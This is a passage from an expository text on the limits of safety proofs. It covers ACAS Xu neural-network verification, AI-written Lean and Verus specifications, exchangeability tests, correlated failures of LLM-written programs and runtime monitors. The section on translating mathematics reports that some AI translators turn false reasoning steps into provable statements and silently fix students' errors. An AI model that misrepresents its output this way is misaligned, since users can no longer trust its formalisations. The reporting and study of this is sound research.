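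ACAS Xu is a system that tells a drone when to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, which need less than 3 megabytes in total. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft could be at the same height determine which network runs. That network receives the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

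Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a verifier for these networks. Like other complete verifiers, it searches for an input that violates the property. During the search, it lets some ReLU neurons have wrong values and repairs them one at a time. It considers a neuron's two cases separately only if repeated repairs fail. This saved so much work that Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier verifiers could.

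The researchers tested ten properties, and six held on every network they tested. One of the six, property 3, requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. It covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At these speeds, the aircraft meet after at most

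1,800 / (980 + 960) = 0.93 seconds.

In that time, a strong turn moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways. Property 3 is a weak specification for collision avoidance, because a system could meet it by turning only when it is too late. It is still worth checking, since a network that failed it would be badly wrong.

Property 2 turned out to be the wrong property to check. It requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. The property was false for 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the violations were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory.

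All ten properties concern a single output of a network, but a collision depends on a whole series of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between. Let s be the state of an encounter, N(s) the advisory that the networks give in that state, and F the motion of both aircraft over the next second. Then

next state = F(s, N(s)).

Katz and colleagues proved that N(s) is acceptable for every s in a certain range. The people at risk need a different guarantee, that no permitted starting state leads to a collision. Statements about N alone cannot imply this guarantee, because whether a collision occurs also depends on F. Katz and colleagues left the question open, writing that it would be interesting to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

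### The same networks with moving aircraft

Bak and Tran (2022) carried out such an analysis in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. It is called closed-loop because each advisory changes the networks' next inputs. They made generous assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same height.

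They worked backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Divide all the unsafe states into small cells by position, speed, heading, last advisory and whether the difference in height is changing. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks at each grid point, and keep the states in which they would have given the advisory that leads to the cell.
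4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until one lies outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres), where encounters begin.

If no cell leads back to a starting state, a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid is safe. If a cell does, the researchers replay the encounter with the original networks. If the replay is safe, they use a finer grid.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in it too. In one case, the drone was slow, and the aircraft came too close even though the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range. In another, the drone was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into that path. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right just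 as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These two angles are the same direction, but a neural network receives them as very different numbers, and Bak and Tran suspect this caused the failure.

The properties that Katz and colleagues proved do not rule out any of this. Property 3, for example, applies only to drones flying at 980 feet per second or more. In Bak and Tran's simulations of random encounters at constant height, the drones in unsafe encounters flew at 133 feet per second on average.

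People often evaluate such systems by simulating many encounters with and without the system and comparing the number of near-collisions. As the second encounter shows, a system can do well on this measure while causing some collisions that would not have happened without it, much as prediction sets can have high average coverage while always missing one class.

Simulation was also a poor way to find the failures. At constant height, 1.5 million random encounters contained 17 unsafe ones on average. When the difference in height was changing, the average was 0.07. In 150 million simulations at constant height, no drone in an unsafe encounter flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found an unsafe encounter with a drone flying at 882.

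Bak and Tran proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cells in 32 minutes. The proof covers only the version of the system that rounds its inputs, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,000 feet per second, close at 2,000 feet per second, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks. The property they proved is much closer to what people need than property 3, but it is still slightly too weak.

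These findings concern an early prototype of the neural networks, not the original lookup table or any system in service.

### Mathematical statements translated by AI

Engineers chose the ACAS Xu properties by hand. Language models now write many formal statements as well as proofs, and they can mistranslate a false claim into a formal statement that is provable.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) gave translation programs deliberately wrong steps of reasoning to turn into Lean. One was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. One program, Kimina, translated the step with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is impossible and any conclusion follows from it, including the false one. When given the version with 45, Kimina correctly made x a real number.

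The researchers tested eight translators on 12,784 correct steps and an altered version of each. A separate program tried to prove or refute every translation. All four specialised translators (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) often turned wrong steps into provable statements. Goedel was the best at translating correct steps, but it also made this error most often on the three harder sets of problems. The four general-purpose models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen Plus, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7) made it much less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the specialised translators learned to repair errors because their training favoured provable statements.

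The need to produce valid code can have the same effect. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the Lean version would not compile until the system corrected the mistake.

Code that compiles may still express the wrong claim. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of a theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, meaning that some point has a value at least as high as every other point's. If the translator swaps two phrases, the statement becomes "for every point, some point has a value at least as high." Both versions compile in Lean, but the second is trivially true because each point can serve as its own example.

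Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured this gap on 227 statements from university textbooks. Their agent, which used GPT-5.2 with search tools and feedback from the Lean compiler, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements. Only 57.7% both compiled and had the right meaning according to two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite 89.5% and 60.5% for the same paper, apparently from an earlier version.) Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the judges' 67 rejections, so most of the gap was real. Compiler feedback contributed to the gap. On average, it raised the compilation rate by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were translations that the judges rejected.

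The seven systems that translated each statement in one attempt had gaps of 1.3 to 21.2 points. They were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Herald, StepFun, Goedel and two versions of Kimina.

Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote code that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements from each model. A further review by AI models found that only 4 of the 54 rejected translations were wrong. Nobody reviewed the accepted ones, Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, the 30-point gap probably no longer holds for the best models on textbook mathematics.

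### Program specifications and system models written by AI

Agarwal and colleagues asked six models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The specifications were for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and each had to define the valid inputs and the correct outputs. The researchers then ran each specification on the site's official tests and on inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's programs.

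The table shows the share of problems for which a model's specification passed every test. The last column counts only the tests with valid inputs and correct outputs, which a specification can pass even if it is too permissive.

| Model | All tests | Valid inputs and correct outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
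| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

Of the GPT-5.3 Codex specifications that accepted everything they should have, about a quarter also accepted invalid inputs or wrong outputs. A specification that accepts wrong outputs is weak because an incorrect program could pass verification against it. Many of the last three models' failures were less dangerous because the specifications did not compile.

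Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification, and found that it could write a correct Python program for 153 of them, so it had often understood the problem. It was also unreliable at reviewing its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 faulty ones.

Engineers often write a simplified formal model of a large existing system before trying to prove something about it. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI can write such models in TLA+, a language for describing how a system's state may change. The test used eleven real systems and four language models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. To measure conformance, the researchers recorded what the real system did and checked whether the formal model allowed it. On Etcd's version of the Raft protocol, the highest conformance score was 15%.

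SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports newer results for eleven language models. Most scored near 100% on syntax, but the leading ones averaged about 46% on conformance to the real code. When the researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, it essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper's leader election kept every vote a server had cast, while the real code replaces the old vote with the new one, so a proof about vote counts in that model would not apply to ZooKeeper.

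The researchers' own agent, Specula, gets full marks for conformance on the current tasks, so the low scores are not a fixed limit. However, the test covers only the code that ran during recording.

### What writing and reviewing a specification can catch

Defenders of verification reply that writing a specification makes hidden assumptions explicit, and that a short specification is easier to review than a long program.

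Good evidence supports the first claim. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, describe a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, an engineer has to decide whether memory can run out and which operations are indivisible. They also report that an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise an existing software package, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Even the imperfect models in SysMoBench reproduced known bugs in five systems.

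A verifier can also reveal an assumption that nobody wrote down. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025), five AI-written programs assigned a directory to a user who did not exist. The verifier accepted them, but its output included the condition that the user must exist, so a reader could have spotted the problem. Overall, 79.8% of the programs the verifier accepted were correct.

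A specification can look meaningful without testing anything. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter article from March 2026, describes an AI-written model that lets a computer import data if the data are signed or if the computer's policy allows unsigned data. One of the model's checks is that unsigned data are refused when the policy forbids them. This follows immediately from the definition, so the check is vacuous. The article reports that AI tends to write obvious properties like this and to miss subtle ones, such as those about failures that develop over several steps.

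Short specifications can also mislead human reviewers. One textbook statement in Zhang and colleagues' study says that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Its translation into Lean looked right, but Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave the translation scores of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

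The reply is most convincing for properties like "the program never crashes" and "never makes a memory error". The rules of the programming language or the processor define these errors, so a reviewer doesn't need to know what the program is for. The same definition works for many programs. The Anthropic and Theorem project generated its statements automatically, so people can review the method once, although they still have to check what each test program does.

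Specifications of what a program should return are harder, because each program needs its own. Reviewers can still test them on examples with known answers, as Agarwal and colleagues did, as long as the examples include wrong answers as well as right ones.

The reply is much weaker for "the system does no harm". Whether an action does harm depends on the surroundings and the people affected, so any formal definition needs a model of both. The sentence is short only because it omits that model. It also does not specify what people want. A collision-avoidance system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one meets the specification "fewer collisions than without it" but fails "never causes a collision". Formalising the two requirements clarifies the difference but does not settle which one to adopt.

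Engineers can replace "no harm" with a more precise property, such as "the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same height". This property is easy to review, but a system could meet it by turning the drone into the path of a third aircraft. To catch that, the reviewer has to think of an aircraft that the specification does not mention.

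## Which assumptions can be checked by observation

The assumptions behind safety guarantees fall into four groups, according to what anyone can find out about them before relying on the proof. Some are much easier to check or control than others. An administrator can look up a processor's model number in seconds, and an engineer can choose the order in which a program adds its numbers, but no reviewer can discover by measurement that a specification has left out a third aircraft.

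### Four kinds of assumption

Developers can make some assumptions true by design. If a verifier's bounds hold only when the computer adds numbers in a certain order, they can write the program to use that order. If a privacy proof assumes Poisson sampling, they can write a Poisson sampler. Such assumptions can still fail if the code has a bug or somebody later changes the batch size.

A finite check can settle other assumptions. A proof checker verifies each step of a proof and accepts or rejects it. A program can test whether its input satisfies the entry assertion. One example that meets all of a theorem's premises shows that they do not contradict one another, and a search for such an example would have exposed the vacuous theorem about SP1. The user still has to trust the checking tool, but there are no further cases to examine.

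Data can refute a third group of assumptions, but no amount of data can confirm them. For example, two measurements can disprove the assumption that performance changes by at most 2 per unit change in a setting. Exchangeability and the privacy parameter ε also belong to this group, as do the unproved mathematical conjectures on which some proofs rely, at least until someone proves them. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two long-trusted conjectures, the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, in "Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...". They lowered the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths.

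We cannot test the remaining assumptions with present data, because they depend on future events or on questions nobody has asked yet. In January 2020, nobody had sales records from July 2020. An attacker may invent a new kind of change next year. A specification may give the wrong result in a case people have never considered.

A tester can also refute some of these assumptions by finding an attack outside the threat model or a case that the specification gets wrong, but someone has to think of the attack or case first. A test of exchangeability instead follows a fixed procedure, uses data that the system produces anyway, and has a known rate of false alarms. The boundary between testable and untestable assumptions is not sharp, and a distribution shift that nobody could test for last year becomes testable once it has begun.

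| Assumption | Kind | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| The computer adds numbers in a known order | Design | Write the program to use that order |
| Training uses Poisson sampling | Design | Write the sampler that way |
| An attacker can reach only one of five sensors | Design | Separate the sensors and lock them |
| Every step of a proof is valid | Finite check | Run a proof checker |
| The processor matches the one in the theorem | Finite check | Look up the model number |
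| A theorem's premises are consistent | Finite check | Find one case that meets them all |
| The data so far are exchangeable | Refutable only | Bet against it, as described below |
| Performance has a slope of at most L, or a norm of at most B | Refutable only | Look for measurements that need a higher value |
| Training is private with parameter ε | Refutable only | Audit the program |
| Attack strings stop working after k changes | Refutable only | Look for one that still works |
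| People react to a robot no more strongly than its planner allows | Refutable only | Watch for a stronger reaction |
| The formal model of a chip or operating system is accurate | Refutable only | Look for behaviour that the model excludes |
| Future data will resemble the calibration data | Untestable at present | Keep testing as data arrive |
| Attackers will make only the listed changes | Untestable at present | Invent new attacks |
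| The specification captures what people need | Untestable at present | Ask people about more cases |

The wording of an assumption can change its place in the table. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) points out that shuffling a dataset makes it exchangeable. A researcher can therefore make exchangeability true by design for a finished dataset, but not for this year's records combined with next year's, which aren't yet available to shuffle.

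### Why measurements limit only one side

Suppose an engineer measures a controller's performance at the settings 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The measurements have no noise, and every one is 2. Performance may be constant, with a slope of zero everywhere. It may also fall by 5 between 0.50 and 0.505 and recover by 0.51, with a slope of 1,000 in each direction. In that case, if the safety threshold is 1, the setting 0.505 is badly unsafe, but all 101 measurements are the same as if performance were constant.

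Measurements at separate points can't give the upper limit on slope that a safety proof needs, because the measured function could spike between them. A spike of height h fits between measurements a distance s apart if its slope is at least 2h/s. When measurements are 0.01 apart, a spike of height 5 needs a slope of at least 1,000. Measuring ten times as densely raises that to 10,000 but does not rule out the spike. The measurements do give a lower limit on the steepest slope. If two neighbouring measurements 0.01 apart differ by 0.3, the slope must reach at least 0.3/0.01 = 30 somewhere between them.

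Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, showed that many statistical questions are one-sided in this way. For example, we can sometimes conclude from data, with 95% confidence, that an unknown distribution has at least three modes, or peaks. We cannot conclude that it has at most three, because a distribution with a thousand extra tiny peaks would produce practically the same samples. Since the number of modes has no upper limit among the distributions that fit the data well enough, Donoho's procedure reports the smallest number among them.

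*Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* states that usually no informative band can contain an arbitrary curve with a guaranteed probability, so the statistician has to assume something about the curve, such as a limit on its roughness. SafeOpt's band needs the norm of an unknown function for the same reason. A better proof might replace the norm with a different assumption about the function, but it would still need one.

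Random trials can put an upper limit on the share of settings that are unsafe, though they cannot show that there are none. The spike above covers 1% of the range, so a random sample of 300 settings has about a 95% chance of including at least one inside it. If all 300 were safe, the engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of settings are unsafe.

The same difficulty limits what conformal prediction can guarantee for individuals. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Marginal coverage of 95%, which is an average over all patients, would allow the ranges to be wrong for everyone under 25. A patient would therefore prefer conditional coverage, a 95% guarantee for people with exactly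 the same age, history and symptoms. Earlier work had proved that a method can guarantee this for every possible distribution only if its ranges have infinite average length. When features such as blood measurements vary continuously, the old data contain nobody exactly like the new patient, and the response might jump at that point, like the spike between two measurements.

Barber and colleagues studied whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve, such as at least 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude solution is ordinary conformal prediction with a 99.5% target. The method then misses 0.5% of all patients, and even if all of them belong to one group that makes up a tenth of the population, it misses only 5% of that group. The resulting ranges are usually very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no other method can do substantially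 better if the guarantee must hold for every such group and every distribution. Narrower ranges are possible if someone chooses a limited collection of groups in advance, such as sets of patients who are similar by some measure, but the guarantee then covers only those groups.

### Betting against exchangeability

A test of exchangeability can run for as long as a system is in use. It imitates a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new example as follows:

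1. Choose a bet. One possible bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 if the number p in the next step is below one half, and by 0.5 otherwise.
2. When the next labelled example arrives, compute its score. Let p be the share of all examples so far, including this one, with a score at least as high, with ties broken at random.
3. Multiply the wealth by the result of the bet, and repeat.

As in conformal prediction, exchangeability makes every rank equally likely for the new score. The average multiplier is then (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to make a profit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches C times the stake is at most 1/C. Reaching 20 times the stake is therefore evidence against exchangeability at the 5% level. *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift* (2024) treats a wealth of 10 as evidence at the 10% level and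 100 as evidence at the 1% level. Because the bound covers the whole sequence of bets, an operator can check the wealth after every example without raising the rate of false alarms.

Suppose a shift makes new cases harder, so that p is below one half 80% of the time. In ten bets the gambler typically wins eight and loses two, which multiplies the wealth by 1.5⁸ × 0.5², or about 6.4. At that rate, the wealth reaches 20 after about 16 cases. If p is below one half only 55% of the time, this bet gradually loses money. The best bet of this type, with multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9, takes about 600 cases to reach 20. By then the shift may be harder to detect, because the new cases will have joined the comparison group and their ranks will be returning to normal.

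The gambler may use earlier values of p to choose a bet, but not the examples themselves. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a gambler who bets fairly on the full data can never gain anything, however strong the shift, because the bet has to be fair for every exchangeable source. A bet that the next photograph will be blurred, for instance, is unfair because it would be profitable against an exchangeable source that produces mostly blurred photographs. The ranks avoid this problem because they have the same distribution for all exchangeable sources.

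If the wealth stays low, the data may be exchangeable, or the gambler may have chosen the wrong bets. The example strategy bets on harder cases, so it would lose money if the cases became easier. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) noted that nobody had proved in general that such tests eventually detect a violation, or how quickly their wealth grows. The threshold of 20 is also stricter than a short test needs. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) finds a lower threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% over 200 examples, but the rate rises above 5% if monitoring continues.

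*WATCH* (2025) develops tests of this family for monitoring deployed AI. Their main practical limitation is that they need labels, because the score measures how badly the true label fits. Suppose a system assesses 100 patients a day and the correct diagnoses arrive 30 days later. After a shift, the system will have made 3,000 predictions before the test can use the first diagnosis from after the shift. The operator can avoid the wait by scoring the inputs alone, but as the wildlife-camera example showed, this does not detect a change in the labels that go with them.

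Even when labels arrive immediately, the test covers only cases that have already happened. For example, perfectly exchangeable sales records up to January 2020 would have contained no sign of the coming pandemic.

### Algorithms that can reject the data

When a proof doesn't need the full strength of an untestable assumption, researchers can sometimes replace it with a weaker one that they can test on a sample. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) applies this idea to agnostic learning, in which the labels may contain errors and the algorithm has to find a classifier almost as accurate as the best one in a given class. The paper's main example is halfspaces, which are classifiers that separate two categories with a flat boundary. Fast algorithms exist for this task if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution.

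No finite sample can confirm that a distribution is even close to Gaussian in total variation distance. Suppose someone draws a trillion trillion values from a Gaussian, then picks inputs at random from that list. Any sample of practical size will look Gaussian. Yet the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum, because the list is finite and a Gaussian has probability zero of producing any value on it.

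But the algorithm would work just as well on the list. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan showed that it works as long as certain averages, called low-degree moments, are close to those of a Gaussian. These include the average of each input value, of its square, and of products of several values. Once the program has discarded extreme values, it can estimate these averages from a sample with high confidence. Their method therefore pairs the learning algorithm with a tester that estimates the moments and rejects the data if they are too far from the Gaussian's.

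The tester and learner must together meet two conditions. Whatever the distribution, the tester must be unlikely to accept the data when the learner's classifier is worse than promised. If the inputs are Gaussian, the tester must be likely to accept them, which rules out a tester that rejects everything. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) explains that this approach avoids having to test the distributional assumption directly, which is impossible.

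Sometimes an assumption takes too long to test in practice, even though the algorithm that relies on it is much faster. One example is learning monotone functions, whose output never switches from yes to no when an input changes from 0 to 1. The known learning algorithm's running time grows roughly as 2 to the power √n, where n is the number of inputs. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any tester and learner together need time that grows as 2 to a power proportional to n. For 100 inputs, ignoring constants and smaller factors, the learning algorithm alone takes about a thousand steps, while a tester and learner together need about 10³⁰.

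The tester also assumes that later inputs will come from the same distribution as the sample. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) removes this assumption. Its algorithms take labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the setting where the classifier will be used, and return either a classifier or "reject". If they return a classifier, its error on the new data is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however the new inputs are distributed. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithms must return a classifier with probability at least 1 − δ.

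One method compares all the halfspaces that could plausibly have produced the training labels. These halfspaces label most inputs the same way and differ only in a narrow region near the boundary. The algorithm counts how many of the new inputs lie in that region. If there are few, all the plausible halfspaces give nearly the same answers on the new data, so the algorithm can use any of them. It rejects if there are many, because the training labels then don't determine the right answers.

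This reasoning requires one halfspace to classify both the old and the new data correctly. When no classifier in the class does so, the guaranteed error bound is a multiple of λ, plus ε, where λ is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues proved that no algorithm of this kind can avoid the dependence on λ. If the labels change while the inputs look the same as before, the algorithm has to accept the new data, but λ may be so large that the bound is worthless. As with per-class coverage, nobody can calculate λ without labels for the new data.

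These algorithms also handle only simple classifiers, such as halfspaces, small decision trees and short logical formulas, and their proofs assume that the training inputs have a convenient distribution. This line of work has no comparable algorithm for large neural networks. The algorithms are guaranteed to accept only when the training and test distributions are equal, so they may reject harmless shifts, and rejections may be frequent in practice.

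### How many runs a rare failure needs

Testing can put an upper limit on a failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability that n runs in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. After n runs without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

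Whether that is practical depends on how long each run takes. Three million runs of a program that answers in a tenth of a second take three and a half days, but if each run is an hour of driving, they take 342 years. Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

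Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what someone with no other knowledge of a system should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Their formula for the chance that it will survive another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance that it will run another million is about one in a thousand. Any greater confidence must come from something other than the test. In one example, a tester who can run the system for only 1,000 hours, but wants to conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a million, must already believe this before the test begins.

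A proof can supply such prior confidence, but the user then needs a reason to be confident in its assumptions. In the example at the beginning, the user had to be 99.999% sure of the assumptions to keep the risk they contributed near one in a million. If the only evidence is that the assumptions have always held before, then by the 3/n rule they must have held on about 300,000 similar occasions to justify that confidence.

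The rule also requires test runs to be representative, so each kind of input must appear as often in testing as in use. This is close to the exchangeability assumption of conformal prediction, and it fails in the same ways. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. An attacker makes this worse by searching for the inputs that testing is least likely to include. A chatbot that passes three million typical conversations may still fail every time on one carefully constructed prompt.

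### Whether failures are independent

Several imperfect safeguards together could be more reliable than testing can confirm for any one of them. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs (p = 10⁻⁶), and the system uses the majority answer. The vote can go wrong only if at least two programs fail on the same input. If their failures are independent, the probability of this is about 3p², or three in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculated that such a system, running once a second, would have about one chance in 100 million of failing within an hour. Without independence, the chance of failure within an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

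*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million more. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

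Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes gives the wrong answer after rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They warned that their result came from one small problem, and said that voting may still be useful even if the benefit is smaller than the theory predicts.

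Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails only on a random half of these. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as many. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as a reason to expect dependence even between versions developed in complete isolation.

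AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used it to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 language models, and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

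Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, a group's vote would have failed on average only about 0.3 times in a million tests. The 115 expected coincidences, spread over the 1,128 possible pairs of programs, come to about 0.1 per pair, and each group of three contains three pairs.

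The choice of programming language made little difference. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) counts coincident failures separately for each language and finds between 424 and 426 in all three, although independence predicts only 6 for Pascal, 6 for Rust and 57 for Python. Almost all the troublesome inputs therefore made several programs fail in each language. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which all the programs shared.

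Voting among programs works better when they come from different models than when one model writes them all. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%.

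Language models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote often produced a wrong one.

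In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If the three models' errors vary equally, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that their errors tend to be more strongly correlated. Correlated errors weaken any plan to make advanced AI safer by having several models check one another.

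These experiments refute independence at failure rates high enough to measure, but Butler and Finelli explain why no experiment can confirm it at the rates that matter for critical systems. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the programs were independent.

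Engineers can support the assumption that hardware fails independently by putting redundant processors in separate cases with separate power supplies and shielding them from one another. Butler and Finelli considered independence a reasonable assumption for physical faults in such equipment, but one that nobody can prove or test. These precautions don't protect against a design mistake that all the processors share.

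### Monitors that check the model during use

A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether observations still fit the assumptions. It only has to detect when the assumptions fail, early enough for the system to respond safely, and does not have to establish that they will always hold.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) showed how to generate monitors with a proof that they check the right things. Its running example is a water tank. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, and the controller can add or remove up to 1 litre per second and measures the level at least every 2 seconds. If the level is x, the controller may add at most (100 − x)/2 litres per second. At 99 litres, it may add at most 0.5 litres per second, which would just fill the tank in 2 seconds. A proof done in advance shows that a tank following this model never overflows.

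ModelPlex then derives from the model a list of conditions on the measurements. For the tank, the monitor checks that the controller chose a permitted flow, that no more than 2 seconds have passed, and that the level has changed by the flow multiplied by the time. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if all the conditions hold, what just happened is possible in the model, so the safety proof applies to the current run. As with a safety filter, the controller can be any program. If a condition fails, the system switches to a fallback that the engineers proved safe within the model, such as draining the tank.

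The fallback must start before the tank overflows. Suppose rain adds 0.1 litres per second that the model does not include. If the tank starts at 99 litres with a flow of 0.5 litres per second, it would contain 100.2 litres after 2 seconds, so it overflows before the monitor's next check. As with the robot on a slope, the engineers can allow for this by reducing the permitted flow by 0.1 litres per second. The tank then contains exactly 100 litres at the next check, while the model predicts 99.8. The monitor detects the difference, and draining at 1 litre per second lowers the level despite the rain.

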